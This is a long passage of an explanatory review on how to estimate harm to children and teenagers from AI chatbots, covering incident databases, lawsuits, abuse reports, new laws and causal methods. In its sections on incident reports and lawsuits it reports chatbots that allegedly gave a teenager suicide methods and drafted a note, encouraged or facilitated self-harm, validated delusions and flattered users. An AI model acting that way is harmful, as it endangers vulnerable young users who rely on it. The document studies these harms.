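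Evaluators working inside a company could do more, but to check a figure such as the 0.15%, they would need the written definition and a random sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations. They would have to label these without seeing the classifier's decisions, with enough unflagged ones to estimate sensitivity. To estimate a rate for teenagers, they would also need some accounts with reliable ages. An evaluator who may study how models behave but not what users write can't do any of this, even inside the company.

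Privacy is an obstacle because the most important conversations are those in which a child discloses abuse or plans a suicide. Evaluators could read them on the company's own systems, with names removed, and take away only the totals. The company could then publish the flagged share, the precision and the estimated sensitivity for each age group without releasing any conversations. Outsiders could use those numbers to estimate the true share of users in distress, but they would still need to know what share of those users received a bad reply.

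## What incident reports can and cannot show

Company records cover almost every user of a product, but they seldom show what happened to a child after the chat. An incident report usually starts from the outcome. A parent, a doctor or the young person connects an injury with a chatbot, and a journalist, court, regulator or database records the case. Most cases are probably never recorded.

### From an injury to a record

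Suppose the swimmer in the earlier example follows her diet plan and faints at training. Her coach will notice, but for the case to appear in an incident report, someone also has to link the fainting to a chatbot. That is unlikely unless a doctor asks where she got the diet or a parent reads her chats. Whoever makes the link then has to tell somebody outside the family, and a journalist, court, regulator or database editor has to accept the case.

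Some harms are much more likely than others to appear in incident reports. In an invented example, chatbots cause 1,000 teenagers to need hospital treatment and another 1,000 to lose sleep and fall behind at school.

| Step | Hospital treatment | Lost sleep and schoolwork |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone notices the harm | 950 | 400 |
| Someone links it to a chatbot | 285 | 200 |
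| Someone tells an outsider | 57 | 4 |
| The outsider accepts the case | 40 | 1 |

The two harms are equally common, but the public record contains 40 cases of one and a single case of the other.

Acceptance also depends on what the record-keeper counts as harm. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into "incidents", in which harm occurred, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could. In March 2026 the monitor covered a study of Gabbo, a chatbot toy that misread children's emotions and talked over them. The OECD's *AI-Powered Toys Cause Emotional Harm to Young Children Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) classifies this as a hazard because nobody had reported an injury, even though the entry's title refers to emotional harm. Four months earlier, the monitor had covered toys that gave instructions for lighting matches and discussed adult topics.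 The OECD's *AI Toys Expose Children to Inappropriate and Dangerous Content* (2025) treats that content as direct harm and classifies the story as an incident, without requiring an injury.

The AI Incident Database, another public collection, has an optional scheme for separating harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. But when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) came out, editors had applied it to only 214 incidents.

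### What the 1,331 incidents contain

Jiao and colleagues took their 1,331 incidents involving children from three such collections: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from a repository called AIAAIC, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The OECD's choices therefore affect 86% of the incidents.

Two researchers coded each incident independently and then settled their disagreements. They recorded one harm to the individual child, one wider harm to society, and the main failure behind the incident. To measure agreement, Jiao and colleagues compared the coders' first answers on 150 randomly chosen incidents, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the main failure, both below the conventional threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions.

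The coders also flagged incidents in which the reports couldn't confirm that harm had fully occurred, but they agreed less on this flag (kappa = 0.58). The dataset is therefore a poor guide to how many of the children were injured.

| Harm to the individual child | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, dignity and identity | 475 | 36% |
| Psychological | 409 | 31% |
| Autonomy | 135 | 10% |
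| Physical injury and health | 85 | 6% |
| Privacy and identity | 75 | 6% |
| Six smaller categories | 40 | 3% |
| Too little detail to assign a category | 112 | 8% |

Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the 475 incidents in the first row. Many involve fake nude pictures, like those of the Almendralejo schoolgirls, or other sexual images. The psychological category includes 79 incidents of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm, but it also covers social media, such as TikTok recommending suicide-related videos to French teenagers.

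The published counts don't show how many incidents involve chatbots, because the researchers didn't record the type of system. The closest substitute is a failure category for over-reliance and misleadingly human-like design, which contains 146 incidents, or 11%. It includes the case of the 14-year-old Character.AI user who died by suicide. But it leaves out Snapchat's chatbot, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, because the coders treated that as a violation of social norms. The category may also include over-reliance on systems that aren't chatbots, so the number of chatbot incidents could be higher or lower than 146.

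Filtering by type of harm doesn't reliably identify the chatbot cases. The coders put the fourteen-year-old's death under physical harm, so a search of the psychological category would miss one of the best-known chatbot cases. Since the dataset is public, someone could read the 1,331 summaries and add a column for the type of system.

The number of entries can also differ from the number of children. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025) describes the fourteen-year-old's death, but its explanation also mentions a sixteen-year-old who died. If this was Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI, the entry covers two deaths, one of which also has its own entry. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates but warn that the collections may still record related events separately.

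The dates are unreliable too. The monitor filed that entry under October 2025, but Jiao and colleagues date the Character.AI case to 2024. They generally took dates from the source collections, so some of the sharp rise in incidents after 2022 may reflect when journalists wrote about the cases.

Jiao and colleagues warn that their percentages describe reported incidents, not children's experiences with AI. Journalists tend to report sudden, visible events, while dependence develops slowly and in private. Every case came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or company, so the dataset contains no accounts directly from children.

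### Accounts that people submit themselves

People can also report harm without a journalist or lawyer. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe AI has harmed them or someone close to them, collects accounts through a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the accounts the project received between August 2025 and February 2026. They kept 185 of 237 responses after removing duplicates and those with too little detail. Of these, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

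Only 13 accounts (7.0%) concerned someone under 18, or 7.6% of the 171 accounts with a recorded age. Twelve of the 13 young people submitted their own account. Close relatives submitted 40 accounts, at most one of which concerned a minor.

Minors may not make up 7% of all people harmed by chatbots. Parents may not have known about their children's conversations, or may have gone to a doctor or lawyer instead of a support group. Teenagers may be less likely to find a support group's website, and the serious delusions described in many of the accounts may be less common at their age. The screening may also have removed more young people, since it excluded 31% of first-hand responses but 10% of second-hand ones.

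The two kinds of account also describe different problems. Loss of insight, meaning that people no longer recognise their beliefs as unrealistic, appeared in about 22% of first-hand accounts and 60% of second-hand ones. People who still believe what a chatbot told them have little reason to report harm, so these cases usually become known only if someone else notices. All four accounts of a death by suicide were necessarily second-hand. Collecting only first-hand accounts would therefore miss some of the most serious cases.

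Nobody verified the accounts, and clinicians often disagreed about how to interpret them, with a kappa of only 0.52 on whether an account described delusions. The accounts are still useful for deciding what to investigate. For example, half of the accounts with clear delusions described a chatbot that validated the person's beliefs, so researchers could test how chatbots respond to such beliefs over long conversations.

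### What a lawsuit can reveal

Incident reports can cover young people who have died, whom surveys cannot reach. After Adam Raine's death, his parents alleged that ChatGPT had given him suicide methods, encouraged him to isolate himself and drafted a suicide note, according to the OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025).

Unlike a survey item about "encouragement", a transcript can show who first mentioned suicide, whether the chatbot suggested a helpline, whether it later discouraged the user from calling, and how the conversation changed over weeks or months. Jiao and colleagues point out that a long relationship with a chatbot can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a safety rule. A classifier that checks each message separately could miss such a case, but someone reading the whole transcript might see the pattern.

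A legal complaint gives only one side's account. Lawyers quote the passages that help their client, and a few pages taken from months of conversation may leave out replies that urged the user to get help. Unlike a researcher, a court can order the company to produce the full record, but even that may not show whether the chatbot caused the death.

Families who sue are also unusual. They have to find the conversations, hire a lawyer and be willing to make their child's private messages public. Lawyers have reason to prefer cases with severe injuries and companies that can pay damages, so a teenager who fails a school year because of an obscure companion app is unlikely to become a plaintiff. JCOTS reports that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits in November 2025, but the number of deaths that followed similar conversations could be much larger.

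News coverage is just as uneven. The AI Incident Database lists 38 reports for its entry on the Character.AI death. Its page on *Chatbot developers* lists six reports about a fifteen-year-old boy in Lebanon, whose parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking. The Lebanese entry dates from April 2026, so reporters have had less time to cover it. English-speaking journalists covering a US lawsuit can also quote court documents and report on each new hearing.

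Publicity can change which cases people report later. California named a child-safety law after Adam Raine. The law requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A parent who gets an alert is more likely to link a later injury to the chatbot. The law could therefore increase the number of reports even if it makes chatbots safer.

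### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have long relied on similar evidence. They invite doctors and patients to report suspected side effects without having to prove that the drug was responsible. A few reports of an unusual illness can prompt a proper study. But many side effects go unreported, and the reports alone don't show how many people took the drug safely.

Chatbot reports have the same weakness. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that both AI developers and users report too little. Morrin and colleagues describe their own study as "signal detection", a term from drug safety, and say it isn't an estimate of prevalence.

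Reports of side effects can also jump after news coverage, because more people link a symptom to its cause or learn where to report it. Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 teenagers a month and people report 2% of the cases, or 20. A famous lawsuit then raises the reporting rate to 8%, while safety improvements reduce the number of harmed teenagers by 30%, to 700. Monthly reports almost triple, to 56, even though fewer teenagers are harmed.

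Of the 86 Human Line Project accounts that date the start of the harm, most place it in the second or third quarter of 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and that ChatGPT gained a memory across conversations the same month. Those changes could have harmed more people. But the accounts date from August 2025 onwards, and people may be more likely to report something recent. News of the Raine lawsuit also appeared that August. The dates could therefore cluster this way even if the rate of harm hadn't changed.

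Drug researchers can use sales or prescription figures as a rough denominator. For chatbots, the denominator would be the number of young users, which companies can only estimate. Dividing the 13 minors in the support group's accounts by ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would give about one in eight million, but that result would mostly reflect how few people had found and filled in the form.

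### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how many cases are missing from both. The method is called *capture-recapture*, because biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many of the fish in a second catch have marks. For incident reports, the formula is:

estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both lists

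Suppose a helpline knows of 120 teenagers harmed by chatbots, hospitals know of 80, and 24 are on both lists. The hospitals have found 24 of the helpline's 120 cases, or 20%. If they find the same share of all cases, their 80 cases are 20% of the total, so the total is 400. Of these, 176 teenagers are on at least one list, and an estimated 224 are on neither. The 95% confidence interval for the total, which accounts only for chance, is about 280 to 500.

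The calculation requires both lists to cover the same kind of case, place and period. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. Incident databases break this assumption because they draw on the same news stories.

Suppose there are really 1,000 cases, and 100 of them have been in the news. Each of two databases includes 80% of those 100 and 2% of the other 900.

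| | Cases in the news | Other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| On list A | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| On list B | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| On both lists | 64 | about 0 | about 64 |

The formula gives 98 × 98 ÷ 64, or about 150 cases, when there are 1,000. The lists overlap heavily because they cover the same publicised cases, and this overlap wrongly makes both look nearly complete.

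The OECD monitor's and the AI Incident Database's entries on AI toys seem to come from overlapping news coverage, so finding the same cases in both collections would reveal little about how many cases both had missed. In November 2025 the OECD monitor added an entry on toys that discussed matches and adult topics. Less than three weeks later it added the OECD's *AI Toys Expose Children to Harmful Content and Privacy Risks* (2025), on toys that exposed children to sexual content and dangerous advice. The AI Incident Database has an entry on similar claims about toys from FoloToy and Miko on its page for *OpenAI models*.

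The numbers in Jiao and colleagues' dataset can't be used for this calculation. The formula needs the overlap, but the researchers removed duplicates before arriving at the counts of 1,143, 141 and 47 incidents.

The estimate can also be too high if the overlap is too small. Families who hire a lawyer may stop talking to support groups, and researchers may fail to recognise the same person on two lists. If they found only 12 of the 24 matches in the helpline example, the estimate would double to 800. The Human Line Project removes names and other identifying details before it shares its accounts, which protects the people who wrote them but makes matching difficult.

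Surveying every young hospital patient about chatbots would produce a better second list, because it wouldn't depend on publicity. But if severe cases were more likely to appear on every list, the lists could still overlap too much, which would make the estimate too low.

### What CyberTipline reports count

Counts of official reports can be much larger. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for January to June 2026. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. US companies must report suspected exploitation when they become aware of it.

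The 126,597 figure counts reports that OpenAI filed, not children harmed by ChatGPT. OpenAI says it files a report when it identifies child sexual abuse material or child endangerment on its platforms. A typical case would be an adult uploading an illegal image. The child in the image is a victim of abuse but may never have used a chatbot. The company may also file several reports about one user or one image, as well as supplements to earlier reports. The count would exclude a case in which a chatbot gave a suicidal teenager dangerous advice, unless the case also involved sexual exploitation or another reportable danger to a child.

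The trend is hard to interpret too. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), OpenAI filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The number rose 79-fold in one year and a further 69% in the next. More users, more uploaded images and better detection could each have contributed, and the totals don't separate these from a real increase in abuse.

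National totals have the same problem. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in AI training data, and these reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. About 182,000 others involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of such material since 2023. That figure is closer to a count of children, but it leaves out victims nobody could identify, and it concerns abusive images rather than conversations with chatbots.

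Reporting rules also affect the totals. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025 and reports of online enticement by 158%. NCMEC attributes both increases partly to a 2024 law that required companies to report these crimes. Some companies also send reports of little use. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, was one of 12 companies whose reports mostly did not include enough information to show where the offence took place.

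### What companies will have to report

Few laws require companies to report harmful conversations. By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed laws on chatbots, but JCOTS still lists incident reporting among the gaps.

From July 2027, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. A state office will publish the data, which must not include personal information about users.

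A count of referrals to crisis services could easily mislead. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 conversations in which a user mentions suicide. One refers the user in 9,000 of them and the other in 3,000. The second company will appear to have a third as many users in crisis, although its chatbot fails to refer them far more often. The count also doesn't show how many people received the referrals. To interpret it, researchers would need the number of users referred, their age groups, and an estimate of how many conversations should have led to a referral.

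The law named after Adam Raine, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, goes further. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, it requires an incident reporting mechanism overseen by the state's attorney general, along with independent audits of the companies. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) adds that the audit reports will be confidential, but that the attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028.

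Complaints to the attorney general would have the same gaps as other incident reports, because someone would still have to notice the harm and link it to a chatbot. The audits could be more useful for measurement, since an auditor wouldn't have to wait for a complaint. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes a process for giving qualified researchers anonymised totals from the audits. If those totals included the number of young users and the results of checks on randomly chosen conversations, researchers could start to calculate rates.

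Chatbot companies might not know which users are minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operator can either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. The second option may protect teenagers whom an age-detection system would have missed, but a company that chose it could comply without knowing how many of its users are teenagers.

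## Telling harm caused by a chatbot from harm that would have happened anyway

A family whose son confided in a chatbot for months and then tried to kill himself can't know what he would have done if he had never used it. Many teenagers were in distress before chatbots existed, so some users will come to harm whatever a chatbot tells them. To estimate how much harm chatbots cause, researchers have to work out how much would have happened anyway.

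### How many cases coincidence would produce

In the CDC's 2023 survey of 20,103 US high-school students, 20.4% had seriously considered suicide in the previous 12 months and 9.5% had attempted it (Verlenden, Fodeman and colleagues, *Mental Health and Suicide Risk Among High School Students and Protective Factors*).

Suppose that 640 of 1,000 students have used a chatbot, the same share as in Pew's survey, and that chatbot use has no connection with suicide. Then 9.5% of users and 9.5% of non-users will report attempting suicide in the past year. About 61 students, or 6% of the total, will be users who report an attempt. Some of them will have made the attempt before they first used a chatbot.

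The same reasoning applies to deaths. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, 1,952 Americans aged 14 to 18 died by suicide. If the same number died in a year when 64% of teenagers had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily, and chatbot use had no link to suicide, about 1,250 of those who died would have used a chatbot and about 550, or more than ten a week, would have used one daily.

Background rates also differ between groups. In the CDC survey, 12.6% of girls and 6.4% of boys had attempted suicide. The rate was 19.7% among students who were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning and 6.0% among heterosexual students. An app popular with a high-risk group will therefore have many users who attempt suicide, whatever effect it has on them.

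### Attributable risk

Epidemiologists call the harm that an exposure adds its *attributable risk*:

attributable risk = rate among the exposed − rate the same people would have had if unexposed

Nobody can observe how often young people who used a chatbot would have been harmed without it. Researchers usually substitute the rate of harm among people who did not use one, which works only if both groups would have been harmed at the same rate without chatbots.

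In an invented example, 1,000 teenagers confide in a chatbot and 120 of them (12%) attempt suicide within a year. Among 1,000 teenagers who don't confide in one, 80 (8%) attempt suicide. The raw difference is four percentage points, or 40 teenagers. But the teenagers who confided in the chatbot were unhappier to begin with, and 110 of them would have attempted suicide without it. The attributable risk is therefore one point, or 10 teenagers, and the other three points come from the initial difference between the groups.

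Those 10 attempts are a net figure, because a chatbot can also prevent harm. A boy who would have told nobody about his plans might call a helpline because a chatbot urged him to. The table shows one way to arrive at the 10.

| Teenagers who confide in the chatbot | Attempts with the chatbot | Attempts without it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 who attempt suicide either way | 90 | 90 |
| 30 who do so only because of the chatbot | 30 | 0 |
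| 20 whom the chatbot keeps from doing so | 0 | 20 |
| 860 who don't attempt suicide either way | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 120 | 110 |

If the chatbot had prevented 40 of the 110 attempts instead of 20, the total number of attempts would have been only 100. The attributable risk would be minus one percentage point, even though the chatbot would still have caused 30 attempts.

JCOTS describes a 2026 study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long chatbot use. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. These shares don't apply to ordinary users because the researchers chose people who had reported harm. A reply that discouraged self-harm also didn't necessarily prevent it.

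### Lonely teenagers and chatbots

Teenagers who confide in chatbots may differ from other teenagers for two reasons besides harm from the chatbot. One is *reverse causation*, where the supposed effect comes first, as when a girl turns to a chatbot because she is already lonely. The other is *confounding*, where a third factor, such as a move to a new town, makes her both lonelier and more likely to use a chatbot.

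In a large survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, a third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't determine whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the link. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that the survey covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, gives the number as 15,925 and dates the interviews to between May and August 2026.

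The survey suggests possible confounders. Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, and those who often talked to strangers or online-only friends were lonelier than those who often talked to family or friends they knew in person.

RAND's second survey found a similar pattern for mental health. McBain and colleagues report that 27.7% of those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had asked a chatbot for advice about it, compared with 19.2% of all respondents. That works out to about 30% of those who had asked a chatbot having recently spoken to a physician, against 19% of everyone else. The most likely reason is that young people with problems look for help in several places. But the chatbot question covered any time in the past, so some may have seen a physician because a chatbot suggested it or made them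 feel worse.

Even a difference in sex can create a false link between chatbot use and suicide attempts. In RAND's survey, 25.0% of girls and young women had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, which implies about 14% of boys and young men. Suppose that high-school students follow the same pattern, that girls and boys attempt suicide at the rates the CDC reports, and that chatbots have no effect. The attempt rate would still be 10.4% among students who asked a chatbot and 9.3% among those who didn't, only because the first group has a higher share of girls.

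Researchers can correct for sex because surveys record it, but to correct for earlier distress they would need to know how each teenager felt before first using a chatbot. A single survey can collect that only from the teenager's memory. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, which covers 20,847 people, has the same problem. People who used AI daily had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but they may have been depressed before they started using it.

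*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that the links with poor mental health are strongest when people use AI for social or emotional needs, and mostly absent or reversed when they use it for learning. It is therefore unlikely that all kinds of chatbot use are equally harmful. But these links don't show that chatbot use causes poor mental health, since unhappy people have more reason to turn to a chatbot for comfort.

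### Following the same people over time

Repeated surveys can show whether chatbot use or distress came first. Researchers measure both at least twice in the same people, then test whether early use predicts a later change in distress and whether early distress predicts a later change in use.

The review describes only one such study of adolescents, conducted in China. It found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is the most direct evidence on minors, and it favours reverse causation. However, dependence is only one kind of risk, and a teenager who isn't dependent on a chatbot can still get dangerous advice from it.

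Studies of adults and college students disagree about the direction of the link between chatbots and loneliness. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article published by an app maker, Moen (2026) describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later use. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that students who felt more supported by chatbots later had more social anxiety but, after accounting for anxiety, slightly less loneliness. The researchers describe these links as predictive, not causal.

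Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end, but the researchers found a tiny indirect link. People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to do so a year later, and heavy users at that point spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. Through continued use, each additional standard deviation of early use went with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

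Even that small effect may not be causal. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone who lost friends and became unhappy during the year might have kept using Character.AI for company. The loss of 743 people who dropped out could also have skewed the result, particularly if they included those the app had harmed or helped most. The study gives no separate estimate for minors.

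A longer study of adolescents would be more informative if it began before they used chatbots, which for many children means starting at age nine or ten. Even then, a parent's illness between two surveys could increase both a child's distress and their chatbot use.

### Experiments on style and access

Young people who choose to use a chatbot may already differ from those who don't. Random assignment solves this problem because chance decides who uses one. Researchers can't ethically assign teenagers to a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but they can randomly assign users to one of two safe styles of reply, or ask a random group of users to stop for a while.

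In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested two chatbot styles with 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each child read two short conversations, in random order, about a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and personal and promised always to be there. In the other, it was supportive but pointed out that AI has no feelings.

| Children's average rating, from 1 to 5 | Warm, personal style | Style that stresses it is AI |
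|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Seems human | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Among the 253 children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the warm style and 13.8% preferred the other style.

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's style affects how much children trust it and feel close to it. But the children read the conversations instead of chatting themselves, and the researchers did not measure harm. The sample was also unusual, since 58% of the children had used a companion app.

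Kim and colleagues also found that children who preferred the warm style were more anxious and had worse family relationships than those who preferred the other style. This finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the children's preferences. If anxious children also choose warmer chatbots in real life, a survey would find more anxiety among users of companion apps even if the apps had no effect.

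The review of adolescent mental health cites older experiments that measured behaviour. Adolescents took more risks after an on-screen character encouraged them to, and fewer after one discouraged them. These results suggest that a chatbot could influence what teenagers do, though a risky choice in an experiment is very different from self-harm.

The experiments on access and long use involve adults or don't report on minors. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by about a tenth of a standard deviation, if the published coefficient is standardised) and spent more time with people in person. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after they started using AI again.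 Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, so the result suggests that even ordinary use may displace some human contact. But participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

Another trial, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Their results differ, but the two trials are compatible because the previous one took AI away from regular users, while this one gave people a companion in place of a game.

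Whether a chatbot counts as helpful or harmful can depend on what it is compared with. Antipov cites an experiment at the University of British Columbia in which students' loneliness fell by about 9% when they talked to other students and by 2% when they talked to a chatbot. The chatbot did some good if the alternative was no conversation, but less than a person would have done. For a teenager, the alternative might be talking to a friend, talking to no one or visiting a website that promotes self-harm, and the risk attributable to the chatbot would differ in each case.

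Short trials also can't measure rare injuries. If 9.5% of teenagers attempt suicide in a year, a two-week trial with 1,000 of them would include only about four attempts, too few to compare two groups. Researchers measure loneliness or mood instead, and have to assume these are related to the injuries.

### A teenager's own days

Researchers can also compare days when a teenager uses a chatbot with days when the same teenager doesn't. Temperament, family and past illness are much the same on both kinds of day, so they can't explain a difference between them. None of the studies described here has done this with minors, but researchers could do it by using a monitoring app to identify the days of use and having teenagers record their mood or sleep.

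This method still allows reverse causation. Suppose a boy has 20 bad days out of 100, and he talks to a chatbot after school on half of the bad days but only a fifth of the good ones. He then has 26 days with the chatbot, of which 10 are bad (38%), and 74 days without it, of which 10 are bad (14%). His chatbot days are nearly three times as likely to be bad, even though each day was already good or bad before he opened the app.

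Researchers can better distinguish harm caused by a chatbot from harm that would have happened anyway by asking a young user about their mood several times a day, so they know how the user felt before and after a conversation. Better still, they could ask the user to avoid the chatbot on randomly chosen evenings. Both methods work best for effects that appear and fade quickly, such as lost sleep. They would miss a dependence that builds up over months and affects every day equally.

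### Changes in products and laws

When a company or a state restricts chatbots for minors, teenagers lose access for reasons mostly unrelated to their own mood. But their distress can change at the same time for reasons unrelated to the restriction. KSL's *Utah students report improved mental health, less substance use* reports that the share of Utah students who had attempted suicide in the past year fell from 7.3% in 2023 to 5.6% in 2025. New Hampshire's health department also reports a fall in suicidal thoughts and attempts. Chatbot use was spreading during this time, but that doesn't show that chatbots protect teenagers. If either state had restricted chatbots in 2024, researchers who simply compared rates before and after would have attributed the whole fall to the restriction.

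Comparing places that act at different times avoids this mistake:

estimated effect = change where the rule took effect − change where it did not

Researchers could estimate the effect of a chatbot law by comparing a state that has one with a similar state that doesn't. If the share of young people with suicidal thoughts fell from 20% to 17% in the state with the law and from 20% to 18% in the other, the law's estimated effect would be a fall of one percentage point. The chatbot laws in 16 states could allow such comparisons, and JCOTS reports that ten of them have specific provisions for minors. However, the comparisons would be harder to interpret because the laws differ and companies may change a product in every state to comply with the strictest one.

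The effect would also be hard to detect. If a restriction reduced suicide attempts from 12% to 10% among the 9% of teenagers who use Character.AI, the rate among all teenagers would fall by only 0.18 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 400,000 teenagers in each, far more than the 20,103 the CDC surveyed. Researchers who could identify the Character.AI users would need only about 3,800 in each group. Companies know who these users are but not whether they later attempted suicide, so somebody would have to link company records to surveys or hospital data with consent.

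Researchers could also compare teenagers just under 18 with those just over 18, when OpenAI's extra protections end, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. But people also leave school and home at about that age, and errors in OpenAI's age estimates would make the comparison less reliable.

### What a transcript can prove

Some people argue that we can know a chatbot caused a particular injury without any of these studies. Suppose a chatbot tells a fourteen-year-old to take a specific dose of a medicine she has never heard of, and she takes exactly that dose and collapses. Her transcript and hospital record make coincidence unlikely. Doctors and courts often judge single cases this way, without knowing how common such cases are.

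This argument is harder to apply to suicide, because most of the young people involved were already in distress. But earlier depression doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, since a death can require both depression and the chatbot's influence. A transcript is most persuasive when it contains a turning point. If a boy writes that he is about to tell his mother, the chatbot talks him out of it, and he attempts suicide that night by a method it described, the chatbot probably made a difference. Long intimate conversations are much weaker evidence, because many users who come to no harm have them too.

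Sceptics reply that a transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The boy might have lost his nerve about telling his mother, or found the method on a website. The review recommends caution with highly publicised cases of psychosis linked to AI because there are so few long-term and population studies. There are also no comparable transcripts of harm prevented, since people don't sue when a suicide is averted.

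JCOTS accepts much of both arguments. It finds little scientific evidence for causal effects across the population, but still recommends legislation because some users have suffered extreme harm. These positions are consistent because, even if thirty cases proved that chatbots had caused at least thirty injuries, the net effect on teenagers could still be harmful, neutral or beneficial.

A population estimate also can't establish whether a chatbot caused harm in a single case. In the earlier example, the chatbot caused 30 of the 120 attempts, or 25%, and prevented 20 others. The net increase of 10 is only 8% of the total, and it understates the chance that the chatbot caused a particular attempt because it subtracts the attempts the chatbot prevented.

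## Combining the sources into one estimate

Hinduja and Patchin found that nearly half of young chatbot users had had a bad experience, while OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The survey figure is about 300 times as high, but both could be accurate, because they cover different periods, events and people. Simple arithmetic can adjust for the difference in period, but adjusting for most of the other differences requires new data.

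### From a week to three years

As in the earlier example of 1,000 teenagers, the yearly rate depends on how often the same people recur. OpenAI's figure stays at 0.15% if they are the same every week. If every user has the same independent risk each week, it becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52 = 7.5%

The true figure is probably in between. Suppose 1% of users have a 10% risk each week and everyone else has a risk of about 0.05%. The weekly rate is still 0.15%, but two thirds of each week's cases come from the high-risk 1%.

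| Period | Same users every week | 1% of users at high risk | Equal, independent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Four weeks | 0.15% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| One year | 0.15% | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| Three years | 0.15% | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A survey question about whether something has ever happened covers about three years for a teenager who started using ChatGPT in 2023, so a weekly rate far below 1% is compatible with a survey rate of 20%.

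OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing the share of users with such signs over four weeks as well as over one. A four-week rate close to 0.15% would mean mostly the same people show signs each week, and one close to 0.6% would mean most cases are new. But counting everyone the classifier flagged at least once would overstate the rate, because false positives also accumulate. A weekly false-positive rate of 0.05% becomes 2.6% over a year if the errors are independent.

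### Differences in event, population and age

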